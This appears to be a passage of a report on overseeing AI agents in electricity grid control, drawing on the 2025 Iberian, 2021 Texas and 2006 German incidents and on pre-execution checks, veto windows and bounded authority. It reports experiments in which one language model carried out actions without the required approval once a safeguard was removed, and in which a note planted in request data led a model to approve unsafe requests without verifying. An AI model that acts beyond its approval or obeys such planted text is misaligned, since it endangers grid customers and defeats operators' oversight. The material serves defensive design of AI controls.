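An automatic controller can be very simple. It measures the local voltage, connects a reactor when the voltage stays above one threshold for a few seconds, and disconnects it when the voltage falls below a lower threshold. Engineers choose different delays for neighbouring reactors so that they don't all connect at once, push the voltage too low and then all disconnect. EPRI says RTE already switches about half of its reactors and similar equipment this way. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession,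 which helped prevent a collapse.

Reactors that connect automatically may not have saved the Spanish grid. The panel's simulations found that a larger reactive power margin could have prevented the cascade. But reactors absorb reactive power in fixed blocks, and Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that they cannot replace the continuous adjustment that power stations were supposed to provide. The case for automating them is still strong, because the operators had unused equipment and no time to connect it.

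This is evidence for fast, tested automation, which a simple controller provides without a learned model. An agent built on a language model might also be too slow. The Shenzhen model takes ten-odd seconds to review a switching ticket, while the second and third large losses of generation in Spain came about a second apart. A smaller learned controller could respond in time, but to justify the extra difficulty of testing it, it would need to perform better than automatically switched reactors, not just better than an operator switching them by hand.

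Training such a controller would also be difficult. Europe had never had a blackout like this one, so past records would have been little help, and a simulator includes only what its designers have modelled. Many rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage rose, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the local networks could monitor most of them. If the simulator had left those systems out, the agent would have learned to control a more stable grid than the real one.

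The blackout offers some support for using agents that give advice. Ten minutes passed between the end of the second swing and the final voltage rise. In that time, an agent could have pointed out that the remedy for the swings had raised the voltage while many reactors were disconnected, and asked whether to reconnect some. It could also have warned operators about the missing generator the evening before. But it would have needed the right measurements, and pv magazine reports that operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

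Fixed procedures can also fail. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that the predefined actions operators took to counter the swings made the high voltage worse. It advises grid companies to check established procedures for unintended effects as the grid changes. Setting rules in advance counts as oversight only if someone keeps checking that they still suit the grid.

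### Texas, 15 February 2021

The danger in Texas developed over two hours. Freezing weather was shutting down power stations, and ERCOT could import very little electricity from neighbouring grids. Falling frequency was the main warning sign, and operators could reliably raise the frequency by cutting off customers.

ERCOT had a prepared plan with three levels of emergency. At 12:15 a.m., with its fast reserves at 2,269 megawatts, below the required 2,300, it declared the first level and called on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand. At 1:20 it declared the third level and ordered local grid companies to cut off 1,000 megawatts of demand from other customers. Six minutes later the frequency was back at 60 hertz, but then more power stations failed.

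| Time | Frequency (hertz) | Further load shedding ordered (megawatts) | Total ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | 3,500 | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | rising | 2,000 | 10,500 |

At 1:51, frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer in the protection systems of many generators. Frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at 1:54. Load shedding brought it back above 59.4 hertz four minutes and 23 seconds after the timer started. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, and all of ERCOT's grid might have lost power.

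The operators had less time to decide than the nine minutes on the timer. Frequency took about five minutes to recover after a large order, so an order given more than about four minutes after the timer started would probably have come too late. ERCOT had ordered a 3,000-megawatt cut in load one minute before the timer started. The operators already had a plan and were using the frequency, which changed visibly after each order, to decide how much load to cut and when.

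While operators ordered manual cuts, automatic relays were also protecting the grid. They were set to cut off the first 5% of demand at 59.3 hertz, and a few acted slightly early, disconnecting about 276 megawatts. NERC warns that the full automatic cut, on top of the manual ones, might have pushed frequency or local voltages too high and tripped more generators. The manual cuts therefore had to be coordinated with the relays, and engineers would have to coordinate an agent that shed load on its own with both.

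In advice mode, an agent could have helped by tracking how fragile the grid was becoming. When a small generator tripped at 1:18, frequency fell by 2.59 thousandths of a hertz per second for each 100 megawatts of generation lost. Two minutes later, after another small generator tripped, the rate was 4.35. Frequency was about the same before both trips, so an operator watching only frequency would have missed the change. The agent would also have needed to treat the reserve figures with caution, because ERCOT later found that some companies had been slow to update theirs.

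Apart from speed, accountability is a reason to leave load shedding to people when they have minutes to decide. The temperature in Dallas fell to 4°F (−16°C) that morning, and each order to shed load cut off customers who needed heating. Operators can justify that choice to the public and answer for it, but an agent cannot.

### Remedial action schemes

American grid companies already let some equipment disconnect generators or customers without anyone's approval. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), version 2 of the standard PRC-012, gives the example of two lines that together carry the output of a group of power stations, which neither could carry alone. A remedial action scheme monitors both lines and, when one fails, cuts generation to what the other can carry. Otherwise, an overload might trip the second line before an operator had read the first alarm.

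People decide months earlier which events will trigger the scheme, what it will do and when to arm it, for instance only when the combined flow on the two lines exceeds 500 megawatts. If one of those events occurs while the scheme is armed, it operates automatically.

FERC did not approve the earliest versions of this standard, but it approved version 2 in 2017. Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* says FERC objected that the early versions gave responsibilities to the wrong regional bodies and were "fill in the blank" standards, which left regional organisations to write the actual criteria later. A future standard that told companies only to set "appropriate limits" on AI agents would have the same weakness.

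### PRC-012 applied to an agent

The owner of a scheme must tell the reliability coordinator which conditions trigger it, what it will do and which studies show that it works. The coordinator has four months to review it, and the owner must resolve any reliability problem before switching it on. If an agent chooses its own steps, the company cannot list every trigger and response for review. It could instead submit the full set of actions the agent is able to take.

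The size of that set determines whether anyone can review it. Twelve reactors that can each be on or off give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. For one state of the grid, a program that takes one second per combination could calculate the flows and voltages for all of them in about 68 minutes. Sixty breakers give about 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take more than 30 billion years at the same rate. Both counts leave out the order and timing of the actions, which also affect the result.

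If a single component malfunctions and triggers an automatic scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, avoid cascading failures, and stay within every rating and voltage limit. A single component failure also must not prevent the scheme from working when needed. Engineers know which action to test for a fixed scheme, but an agent could mistakenly take any action within its authority, so the company would have to test the worst one.

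N-1 security gives only limited protection against an agent's mistakes. A secure grid can survive an agent opening one line by mistake, but the agent must then wait until operators have made the grid secure again, because a second mistake could start a cascade. This protection may also be missing when a company most wants help. In the Seattle–Renton example, the grid was already insecure, so opening one wrong line could be enough to start a cascade. If the agent fails to act, a second copy of the same model is a poor backup because it may fail for the same reason.

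PRC-012 relaxes the tests for "limited impact" schemes, whose mistaken operation or failure to operate cannot contribute to a cascade or widespread instability. The western region's older version of this category covered schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 megawatts of demand and 1,000 megawatts of generation. An agent that controls a few reactors in one district might meet a similar test, but one that can open any 500-kilovolt line would not.

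At least every five years, a planning coordinator checks that each scheme still solves its original problem and does not interfere with other schemes or protection. At least every six years, or every 12 for limited-impact schemes, the owner must also test that the scheme works. These intervals suit equipment that rarely changes, but a company may replace an agent's language model several times between checks, and even the same model can act differently when a test is repeated.

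Changes to a scheme's logic require a new review, but correcting an error does not. Lowering the arming level from 500 to 450 megawatts doesn't require one either, because the effect is easy to predict. The line between settings and logic is less clear for an agent. A reworded instruction might alter its choices in situations the engineer never considered, so a company would have to treat many apparently minor edits as changes to the logic.

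Within 120 days of a scheme operating, or failing to operate when expected, its owner must help determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had any adverse effects. If the analysis finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a corrective plan. The questions about effectiveness and adverse effects apply equally to an AI agent. The agent's designers would have to replace the question of whether it responded as designed with something testable, such as whether it stayed within its authority and used current data.

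The number of cases is a bigger problem. A remedial action scheme may operate only occasionally, but an agent that acted 80 times a day would accumulate 9,600 actions before the first analysis was due. Staff could examine every harmful or unusual action and a random sample of the others. They would still struggle to find cases where the agent should have acted but didn't, because no fixed rule defines them. One solution is to run a simple rule alongside the agent and investigate whenever the rule would have triggered an action but the agent took none.

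PRC-012 therefore suits an agent with a small, fixed set of actions much better than one that can improvise. If the set is very small, an ordinary remedial action scheme may be enough.

### Veto windows

A veto window gives the operator a set time to block an action before the agent carries it out. If nobody responds, the agent goes ahead, whereas in approval mode it would leave the grid unchanged.

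The operator may not be able to use the whole veto window. If the window lasts 60 seconds and the operator spends 40 finishing a telephone call, 20 seconds remain to read the plan, judge it and press the button. If the operator notices half of all proposals in time and recognises 70% of the wrong ones among them, the veto stops 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of wrong actions.

In Spain, a 60-second window that opened at the first voltage rise would have closed at 12:33:00, three seconds after the Granada trip. If it had opened at the trip, it would have closed 36 seconds after the separation from France. Nobody would have had a realistic chance to stop a harmful action in that time, and the wait would have delayed a helpful one.

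With several minutes available, the choice between a veto and approval depends on which kind of silence is safer. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *W* the harm it would then do, and *D* the harm from not taking it in time when it is right. Going ahead without an answer is better on average if

(1 − *p*) × *D* > *p* × *W*.

Suppose one proposal in 200 is wrong and a wrong action does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from acting without approval is then 5 units. If delay would do one unit of harm, the agent should wait for approval, but if it would do 20, the agent should go ahead. A company can only estimate these values, and in an emergency the chance of a wrong proposal probably rises along with the harm from delay. The calculation still helps distinguish actions where delay is dangerous, such as connecting a reactor as voltage climbs, from those that can safely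 wait, such as opening a line to save money on redispatch.

The software must limit how many veto windows run at once, because an operator with five countdowns on the screen will let some expire unread. It should hold back actions that can wait and, for each proposal, show what will happen if the operator vetoes it.

### Bounded authority

Bounded authority limits an agent to certain equipment and actions, under stated conditions. For example, a company might let an agent connect and disconnect twelve reactors, but only while their voltages stay between two limits and the measurements are less than ten seconds old. The agent could switch each reactor at most once every ten minutes. The permission could expire at the end of the shift unless an operator renews it. A program outside the agent has to enforce the limits, because an agent that misjudges the grid may also misjudge whether it is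 within its authority.

The limits should cover totals as well as single actions. Forty adjustments of 10 megawatts may each look harmless, but together they move 400 megawatts. Reactors also wear out with frequent switching. EPRI found that operators had switched one Spanish reactor six times in three hours, and an agent could do that in minutes.

Limits on an agent that suit an ordinary day can be too tight in an emergency. ERCOT's operators ordered 7,500 megawatts of load shedding between 1:45 and 1:55. An agent limited to 1,000 megawatts every ten minutes could not have saved the grid, but one allowed to cut 7,500 could black out several cities by mistake. A company can avoid this choice by leaving large load shedding to operators and fixed relays, and giving the agent only actions whose worst result the company can tolerate.

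The agent's authority should end under conditions that can be measured independently of the agent, such as a state estimator that has stopped solving, power swings above a set size, or more than two lines tripping within ten minutes. RTE's 2021 competition showed that an agent's own confidence is a weaker trigger.

### Returning control to people

An agent is most likely to hand control to the operator when the grid is in serious trouble. The operator then has little time to act, and probably understands the grid's condition less well than someone who had been controlling it all along. On 28 April 2025, an agent that handed over at 12:32:30 would have left Red Eléctrica's operators 27 seconds before the Granada trip. A person would formally have been in control during the blackout, but nobody could reasonably have blamed that person for it.

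A company can estimate the minimum notice for a useful handover by adding up the time each step takes. Reading a short briefing might take two minutes. The engineer in the ACAT pilot needed about eight minutes to solve a scenario unaided, and load shedding in Texas took about five minutes to work, which brings the total to about 15 minutes. The estimate is rough, but it shows that a handover with two minutes left cannot depend on the operator finding a new remedy.

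When too little time remains for a person to decide, control should pass to a simple fallback, such as automatic reactor controllers or a remedial action scheme that engineers have already approved. The operator should receive an alarm at the same time and can take over once the grid is steadier. Designers need to build the fallback before the agent goes into service and keep it working even if nobody has needed it for years.

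If all reactor switching runs through the agent, an operator who stops it has to switch reactors manually, which was too slow in Spain. The stop control should block new commands from the agent while local controllers keep working. The operator also needs to know which commands are still on their way to substations.

A good briefing would list what the agent has just changed, what it was about to do, which limits are closest to being breached and which remedies it has already tried. For each piece of equipment, the display should show whether the operator or the agent has control. Otherwise an operator could disconnect a reactor to raise the voltage while the agent, still in control of the next substation, connects another to lower it.

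It is safer for an agent to hand over part of its work early than all of it late. When power swings begin, for example, the agent could return line switching to the operators and keep control of only its reactors, so that the operators would start working on the problem while the grid still had some margin. These early handovers will often prove unnecessary, and each one takes attention from other work, but they also give operators regular practice at taking control while mistakes are still easy to correct.

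## Checking an action before it reaches the grid

On the evening of 4 November 2006, operators at E.ON Netz, a German grid company, switched off a high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could pass down the river Ems. They had just calculated the flows on their grid and found every line within its limits, but they had not calculated what would happen if another line then failed. Thirty-two minutes later, the continental European grid broke into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. A program can run that calculation before any command is sent, whether a person or an AI agent proposed the action. The protection this pre-execution check provides depends on the data and limits it uses, some of which were wrong in 2006.

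### Northern Germany, 4 November 2006

The *Final Report* published in January 2007 by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid companies, first describes how a planned line shutdown was rescheduled. The shipyard had first asked E.ON Netz to switch off the Conneforde–Diele line, a pair of 380-kilovolt circuits, at 01:00 on 5 November. E.ON Netz studied the request and told its neighbours, TenneT and the German company RWE, which studied their own grids. All three expected heavy flows but a secure grid, and agreed to limit power trade into the Netherlands during the planned shutdown.

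On 3 November the shipyard asked to start three hours earlier. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed, but left the outage out of the forecast file it sent to other companies that evening. It didn't tell RWE and TenneT until 19:00 on the day of the outage, when the market rules no longer allowed them to reduce the trade.

At 21:30 E.ON Netz's staff judged from experience that the grid would still be N-1 secure with the Conneforde–Diele line open. RWE did run a contingency analysis, but it left out failures inside E.ON Netz's grid. The investigators later simulated those failures and found that, with the line open, the loss of either of two other lines would immediately have tripped a third, Landesbergen–Wehrendorf, which joined the two companies' grids.

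The two companies also used different limits for that line.

| Landesbergen–Wehrendorf | E.ON Netz end | RWE end |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal limit | 2,000 amperes | 2,000 amperes |
| Highest current accepted | 2,550 amperes, for up to an hour | 1,995 amperes |
| Automatic trip | 3,000 amperes | 2,100 amperes |

E.ON Netz said its operators did not know the settings at the other end. RWE said it had supplied them in a data exchange, last updated in September 2003. RWE also gave them by telephone that evening, after the line over the Ems was open.

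Shortly after 22:05, the flow on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line rose by 100 megawatts and passed RWE's warning level. RWE called E.ON Netz at 22:08 to ask for urgent action. E.ON Netz's operators estimated that connecting two busbars, the metal bars that join lines inside a substation, would lower the current by about 80 amperes. They connected them at 22:10:11 without doing a calculation or consulting RWE. According to the investigators' simulation, this raised the current by 67 amperes. The line tripped two seconds later, others followed, and by 22:10:29 the grid had split.

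UCTE does not count the busbar switching as a cause, because the grid was already insecure. A check would have exposed the mistake, but the operators would still have had an overloaded line and no quick remedy, since redispatch took at least 15 minutes. The check before 21:38 mattered most, because a refusal then would only have delayed a ship. *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), by the European energy regulators' group ERGEG, notes that E.ON Netz apparently left the N-1 calculation to the control room's discretion. The regulators wanted a formal procedure before and after every planned line opening. They also thought the operators had had time to reconnect the line over the Ems.

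### From command to release

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a check for AI agents that makes this calculation compulsory. The agent has no credentials for the control system, so it can only submit requests to the check.

Each request has to be a typed command, meaning an action from a short list with its details in fixed fields. For example, "open branch" needs a line number, and "redispatch" needs a generator and a number of megawatts. The check rejects any command that names a nonexistent line or gives a number outside the permitted range. If the command passes, the check takes a read-only copy of the current state of the grid, including switch positions, demand, generation and equipment limits. It applies the action to the copy, calculates the resulting flows and compares them with the limits.

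If every limit holds, the command goes to the control system. Otherwise the check blocks the command, lists the limits the action would have broken, and passes the case to a person or a separately certified controller. Specific reasons help an operator find another remedy. For example, "Refused: losing line B would load line C to 180% of its rating" identifies the problem, unlike a generic "unsafe action" message.

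In approval mode, the operator's approval has to apply to the same action that the check tested. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built this requirement into an assistant that works on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. Each approval works once, for one tool with one exact set of inputs, and expires after five minutes by default. An agent therefore can't obtain approval for one line and open another. In 1,416 runs with four language models, no action that needed approval went ahead without it. When the researchers removed the protective layer, one of the four models carried out the action without approval in all 45 runs that required it. These actions were simulations and forecasts, not real switching, but the same mechanism could require approval before an agent operates a breaker.

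Conditions on a stressed grid can change significantly within five minutes. In 2006, the flow on the critical line rose by 100 megawatts in about two minutes. The check should therefore run again at the moment of release and cancel the approval if the result has changed.

A check also needs a rule for failed calculations. When a simulation reaches no solution, the Greek system reports the result as unavailable, never as zero violations. It also records missing measurements as missing instead of replacing them with zero. Without such rules, a simulator could fail silently, as the alarm program in Ohio did, and the check could let every action through.

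### The equations and the release rule

Rafy's check uses a simplified calculation called DC power flow, which, despite its name, describes alternating-current grids. It treats the flow on a line as proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends, that is, how far the voltage wave at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other. For the whole grid the equations are

*p* = *A*ᵀ*BA*θ and *f* = *BA*θ.

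Here *p* lists the net power entering the grid at each node, θ lists the voltage angles, and *f* lists the flows on the lines. *A* records which two nodes each line joins, and *B* records how much power each line carries per degree of difference in angle between its ends. The program takes *p* as input, solves the first equation for θ, and uses θ in the second to get the flows.

The release rule is

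*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is a valid command and *F*(*x*, *a*) lies in *S*, and 0 otherwise,

where *x* is the current state, *a* the proposed action and *F*(*x*, *a*) the predicted state after it. *S* is the set of acceptable states. In these states the grid is still in one piece, every line and generator is within its limits, and the action has not cut off more customers than allowed. The check releases a command only if *G* = 1.

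Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside *S* if every command passes through the check, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the prediction is exact. Good engineering can ensure the first two conditions, but no prediction of a real grid is exact.

### Three parallel lines

Suppose three identical lines, each rated for 100 megawatts, together carry 180 megawatts from one town to another. If each line carries 10 megawatts per degree of voltage angle difference between the towns, that difference is 180 ÷ (3 × 10) = 6 degrees, and each line carries 60 megawatts.

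Suppose three identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 180 megawatts in total, and an agent proposes to open one of them. The voltage angle across the lines would grow to 9 degrees, and the remaining two would carry 90 megawatts each. Both would be within their ratings, so a rule that checks only those flows would release the command. But if another line then failed, the angle would reach 18 degrees and the last line would have to carry all 180 megawatts, 80% above its rating. The grid was N-1 secure before the action, meaning that it could lose any one line without overloading the others, but it would not be secure afterwards. E.ON Netz made the same kind of mistake when it relied on a flow calculation that did not include a further failure.

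The set *S* in Rafy's prototype covers only the state immediately after the action. To protect N-1 security, the check must also simulate the loss of each remaining element in turn and release the command only if every result is acceptable.

The agent could make its plan safe by first lowering the flow to 100 megawatts. With one line open, the other two would carry 50 megawatts each, and if one of those failed, the last would carry exactly 100. If the line opens before the flow is lowered, the grid stays insecure until the power stations have responded. A check on a multi-step plan therefore has to test the state of the grid after each step, including the states in which an operator might stop the agent halfway.

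Suppose the database is wrong and each line can carry only 85 megawatts. The first result, 90 megawatts on each line, is then already an overload. The grid was also insecure before the agent did anything, because losing any one of the three lines would have put 90 megawatts on each of the other two. A check that uses the figure of 100 would miss both problems even if its calculations were correct.

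A strict N-1 rule can also block a useful remedy. Suppose one of three lines has already failed, the other two carry 90 megawatts each, and their recorded ratings of 100 megawatts are correct. The agent proposes to reduce the total flow to 120 megawatts. If another line then failed, the last one would have to carry all 120, so the rule blocks the action, even though it would reduce the possible overload from 80% to 20%. When the grid is already insecure, the check needs a different test, such as whether the action reduces the worst overload without creating another.

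### What the calculation leaves out

*Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* (Titz, Witthaut and colleagues, 2025) lists the three assumptions behind DC power flow: lines lose no power as heat, angle differences are small, and voltages stay close to their set values. These assumptions make the calculation fast, but it can't detect voltage problems. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, operators disconnected 17 reactors within ten minutes. A DC check would have passed all of those actions because its equations leave out reactive power.

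NESO found that programs using the full AC calculation were too slow for same-day switching plans. Those programs have to compare huge numbers of plans, whereas a check tests only one plan against the possible failures, so speed is less of a problem.

Titz and colleagues offer a faster method that still accounts for voltage, reactive power and losses. It approximates the AC equations around the grid's present state and solves them once. For each possible line failure, it then corrects that solution using a matrix no larger than three by three, instead of solving the whole grid again. The results agreed closely with full AC calculations and were much more accurate than the DC approximation. A company could use such a method to find the most dangerous failures, then run the full calculation on those.

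Like contingency analysis, even a full AC calculation assumes that the grid will settle into its new state. In 2006 the busbar switching instead set off frequency swings that grew as more lines tripped. Simulating these takes more data and computing time. A company may do better to study beforehand which switching actions could cause such swings and leave those actions off the agent's list.

The check also needs the settings of the protection relays. The line's thermal limit was 2,000 amperes, and E.ON Netz would have accepted 2,550 for up to an hour, but a relay would trip the line at 2,100. A check that used only the first two figures might have treated the loss of one more line as a tolerable short overload. It would probably have rejected the opening anyway, because the investigators found other lines in E.ON Netz's grid where a single failure would overload the parallel circuit, in some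 cases by more than the 25% the company's rules briefly allowed. Still, the check should use the lowest figure that applies to a line, whether that is its rating or the trip setting at either end.

### Results from TwinGridShield

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a standard grid with 14 nodes and 20 lines. A random program stood in for a misled agent and proposed a dangerous action in 421 of 500 trials. Every proposal was in the correct format, so a check that looked only at format released all 421. A filter that searched the agent's input for suspicious wording released 210. TwinGridShield released none and typically took less than a thousandth of a second.

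The perfect score shows that the program applies its own rule correctly. It is little evidence of safety on a real grid, because the check used the same DC model, data and ratings as the test's definition of a dangerous action. Rafy acknowledges this and relies mainly on a second experiment, in which the check kept its original data but the simulated grid differed from them.

| Size of the error | Dangerous actions accepted, wrong loads | Dangerous actions accepted, ratings too high |
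|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The load errors were random, up to the size shown, and partly cancelled out because demand was higher than expected at some nodes and lower at others. The rating errors were all in the same direction. When every line could carry 20% less than its recorded rating, the check accepted almost a third of the dangerous actions.

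That figure depends heavily on how Rafy set the ratings. The test grid has no realistic ratings, so Rafy gave each line a rating 35% above its normal flow, or 25 megawatts if that was higher. On the more heavily loaded lines, cutting the rating by a fifth leaves it only 8% above normal flow (0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08), so some actions that had looked safe caused overloads. The same error would matter much less on a lightly loaded grid. The experiment also excluded cases in which the grid was outside its limits before the action, so it did not test how the check performs in an emergency.

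Ratings on real grids can be wrong by more than 20%. In 2003 the Harding–Chamberlin line in Ohio touched a tree while loaded to only 44% of its rating. No check based on the recorded rating would have caught this, because it would have had no data on whether the trees had been trimmed.

### When the records are wrong

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied what happens when an agent and its check rely on the same faulty records. In a simulated local network with 26 solar installations, an agent or program requested permission for some of them to export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The check had to refuse if the voltage would exceed 105% of its normal value. It used a full AC simulation and a standard test for faulty measurements. With correct records, it approved 3% of the unsafe requests and refused 3% of the safe ones.

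Xia then introduced mistakes of the kind found in real databases. The most harmful was a wrong phase label. Power travels on three conductors, called phases, and a small solar installation connects to just one. If the database lists the wrong one, the simulation shows the voltage rising on a conductor that may be well below its voltage limit, while the real voltage rises on another.

| Mistake in the records | Ordinary check | 0.5% margin | 1% margin | Meters and trial step |
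|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong phase label | 42% | 13% | 0% | 12% |
| Line impedance too low | 24% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Automatic voltage control off but listed as on | 12% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Transformer setting one step out | 14% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| **Safe requests refused, records correct** | **3%** | **51%** | **100%** | **22%** |

The first four rows give the share of unsafe requests that each check approved. Larger mistakes were easier to catch. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, the ordinary check approved no unsafe requests because the measurements no longer fitted the model. But it also refused every safe request, and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the record.

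### Margins and independent meters

The simplest protection against wrong records is a safety margin, such as refusing any request that would bring the voltage within 0.5% of its limit. In Xia's study, this margin stopped most of the unsafe requests that the ordinary check had missed, but it also refused half of the safe ones. A 1% margin refused all the safe requests. Both margins would refuse a smaller share of safe requests in normal operation, because Xia chose requests close to the limit.

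Margins on line ratings have a similar drawback. With the three parallel lines at their recorded ratings, the company can send 200 megawatts between the towns and still survive the loss of one line. If the check assumes 80 megawatts a line to guard against ratings that are 20% too high, the safe total falls to 160. The company loses a fifth of the capacity even when the ratings are correct, and the check would reject the 180-megawatt flow in the example.

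Xia's alternative uses readings from customers' electricity meters, which reach the company by a different route from the data behind the state estimate. The check reads four meters where the simulation predicts the largest rise in voltage, and requires at each that

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit.

Suppose the state estimate puts a node at 103.6% of normal voltage, the meter there reads 104.1%, and the action is predicted to raise the voltage by 1.2 percentage points. The ordinary check adds the rise to the estimate, gets 104.8%, and approves the action. The new check uses the meter reading instead, gets 105.3%, and rejects the action.

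The simulation's prediction may be wrong if the line data are wrong, so the check can add a trial step that carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the change at the meters with the predicted change. If half the request should have raised the voltage by 0.6 points but raised it by 1.0, something in the model is wrong, and the rest of the request has to wait for a person.

Meters and the trial step together refused 22% of safe requests, fewer than half as many as the 0.5% margin did. But for line, control and transformer errors, the margin approved fewer unsafe requests than the meters did. More meters don't always help, because each has its own error and can cause a mistaken refusal. The check refused 11% of safe requests with one meter and 37% with 16. Xia also tested deliberately falsified data and found that independent readings, used as a separate test, stopped far more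 unsafe requests than the ordinary check did.

The meters were only partly independent. Their readings came by a separate route, but the record of each meter's phase came from the same database as everything else. When a phase label was wrong, meters alone reduced unsafe approvals only from 42% to 28%, while adding the trial step reduced them to 12%. Many of the remaining errors went undetected because the trial step made only a quarter of the requested change, which altered the voltage too little to stand out from meter noise.

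High-voltage grids would need other evidence. An operator can carry out a redispatch in stages and watch the flows after each, but can't open a line in stages. Before an operator opens a line, the best independent reading may be the neighbouring company's measurement at the far end of an affected line. Reading customers' meters on demand takes minutes, so the method does not suit the fastest decisions either.

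### Voluntary and required checks

A careful agent might look for independent evidence without being told to. Xia let three language models from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) decide on requests, with access to the simulation, the meters and the trial step. They read the meters in at least 89% of cases. When the records contained a wrong phase label, a simple program that trusted the simulation broke the voltage limit on 13 of 23 unsafe requests. Haiku broke it on four, Sonnet on one and Opus on none.

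The models' checking was easy to disrupt. A note in the request data that verification was not required led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places. Putting the checking rules in the models' instructions did not clearly help with wrong phase labels. Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. With so few cases, these changes could be due to chance.

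In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the complete check as a tool. The simulated grid carried out whatever the agent submitted in the voluntary version, but only what the check had approved in the required version.

| | Used the check | Violations in 164 unsafe cases | Safe export released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, voluntary | 93% | 10 | 77% |
| Haiku, required | almost 100% | 12 | 72% |
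| Sonnet, voluntary | 100% | 11 | 81% |
| Sonnet, required | 100% | 14 | 79% |

Requiring the check did not reduce violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. Almost all the violations came from actions the check had approved, mostly because of wrong phase labels. Once an agent uses the check nearly every time, only a better check can remove the remaining errors.

A grid company still can't leave checking to the agent. Xia also ran a simple program that never used the check. It caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was required, because it could then release nothing. The Greek experiment, with a much smaller language model, also shows that some models go ahead whenever nothing stops them. Even at Haiku's rate, an agent that makes 40 proposals a shift would submit about three unchecked, and the next model might check less often. Requiring the check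 reduced safe export by five percentage points with Haiku and two with Sonnet, which is a modest loss for not having to rely on the model to check. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one simulated local network and one family of models.

### What independence requires

An agent, a check and an operator can all approve the same action for the same wrong reason. In the earlier example, an agent makes 40 proposals a shift, and one in 200 is wrong. An operator who catches 70% of the wrong ones lets through an average of 0.06 a shift, or one about every 17 shifts. Adding a check that catches 95% lowers the average to 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003 a shift, or one about every 333 shifts, if the check's failures are independent of the operator's.

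Now suppose that one wrong proposal in ten comes from a faulty record on which all three rely. None of the three catches those, so they add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 wrong actions a shift. The other wrong proposals add about 0.003, so a wrong action gets through about every 44 shifts. If the check caught 99% of the other errors, that interval would grow only to 49 shifts, whereas halving the number of shared errors would extend it to 78. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a company with a reasonably good check should next spend money on better records and separate measurements.

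Only the check should be able to send commands to the grid, and the agent must not be able to change the check's limits, model or data. If the agent reports that a line is already out of service, the check should look up the line's status instead of accepting the report. Different people should maintain the two systems, or at least review the ratings and trip settings, since separating the programs helps little if one engineer enters the same wrong number in both.

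The check needs at least one source of evidence that the agent did not use, from close to where the action will take effect. Xia found that this evidence has to cover the prediction as well as the measurement, because a correct voltage reading is of limited use if the simulation underestimates the voltage rise. For line limits, a company can compare its figures with those of the neighbouring company at the other end of the line. That comparison would have revealed that two companies had limits of 3,000 and 2,100 amperes for the same line, years before the difference mattered in 2006.

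Independent checks can all miss a failure that spreads from one grid to another. E.ON Netz, RWE and TenneT each judged that their own grid would be secure, and RWE's calculation was independent of E.ON Netz's judgement, but none of them had tested whether a failure in E.ON Netz's grid would trip the line to RWE. Companies that rely on one another's checks need to agree who simulates failures that could spread between their grids. UCTE later recommended that each company's checks include failures outside its own area.

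The operator also needs evidence. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, point out that a language model presents right and wrong numbers with the same confidence, so an operator can't tell them apart without running the tool again. The Greek system partly addresses this by inserting every number directly from the underlying programs instead of having the language model write it. The numbers then match the simulation, but the simulation may still use the wrong rating. The agent's explanation and the check's approval also rely on the same state estimate, so reading both doesn't confirm that the estimate is correct.

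The approval screen should therefore show which measurements and limits the result was based on, how old they are, and which come from an independent source. If an action affects a neighbouring grid, the operator can phone the other control room before releasing it. In 2006, RWE warned E.ON Netz about the limit at 21:41, two minutes after the second circuit opened. The line might have stayed in service if RWE had called ten minutes earlier.

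Operators also need a way to overrule the check, because if its records show the wrong position for a switch, it may block every useful action during an emergency. The agent should never have this power. An operator who overrules the check should have evidence from outside it, such as a field crew's report that the switch is open. The company must then correct the record quickly, because operators who often have to overrule the check when it is wrong will become less likely to respect it when it is right.

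## Testing, change control and records

A pre-execution check limits the harm from a single bad command, but a grid company still needs evidence of how an agent performs to decide which actions to let it propose or take. Tests on stored cases are cheap and safe, but they omit many conditions found on the live grid, where mistakes can cause real harm. A careful company would therefore introduce an agent in five stages: offline cases, simulator exercises with operators, shadow operation, approval mode, and autonomous action within set bounds. It would repeat these stages for each kind of action, since a year of good performance in reactor switching is weak evidence that the agent can safely open 500-kilovolt lines.

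### Offline cases

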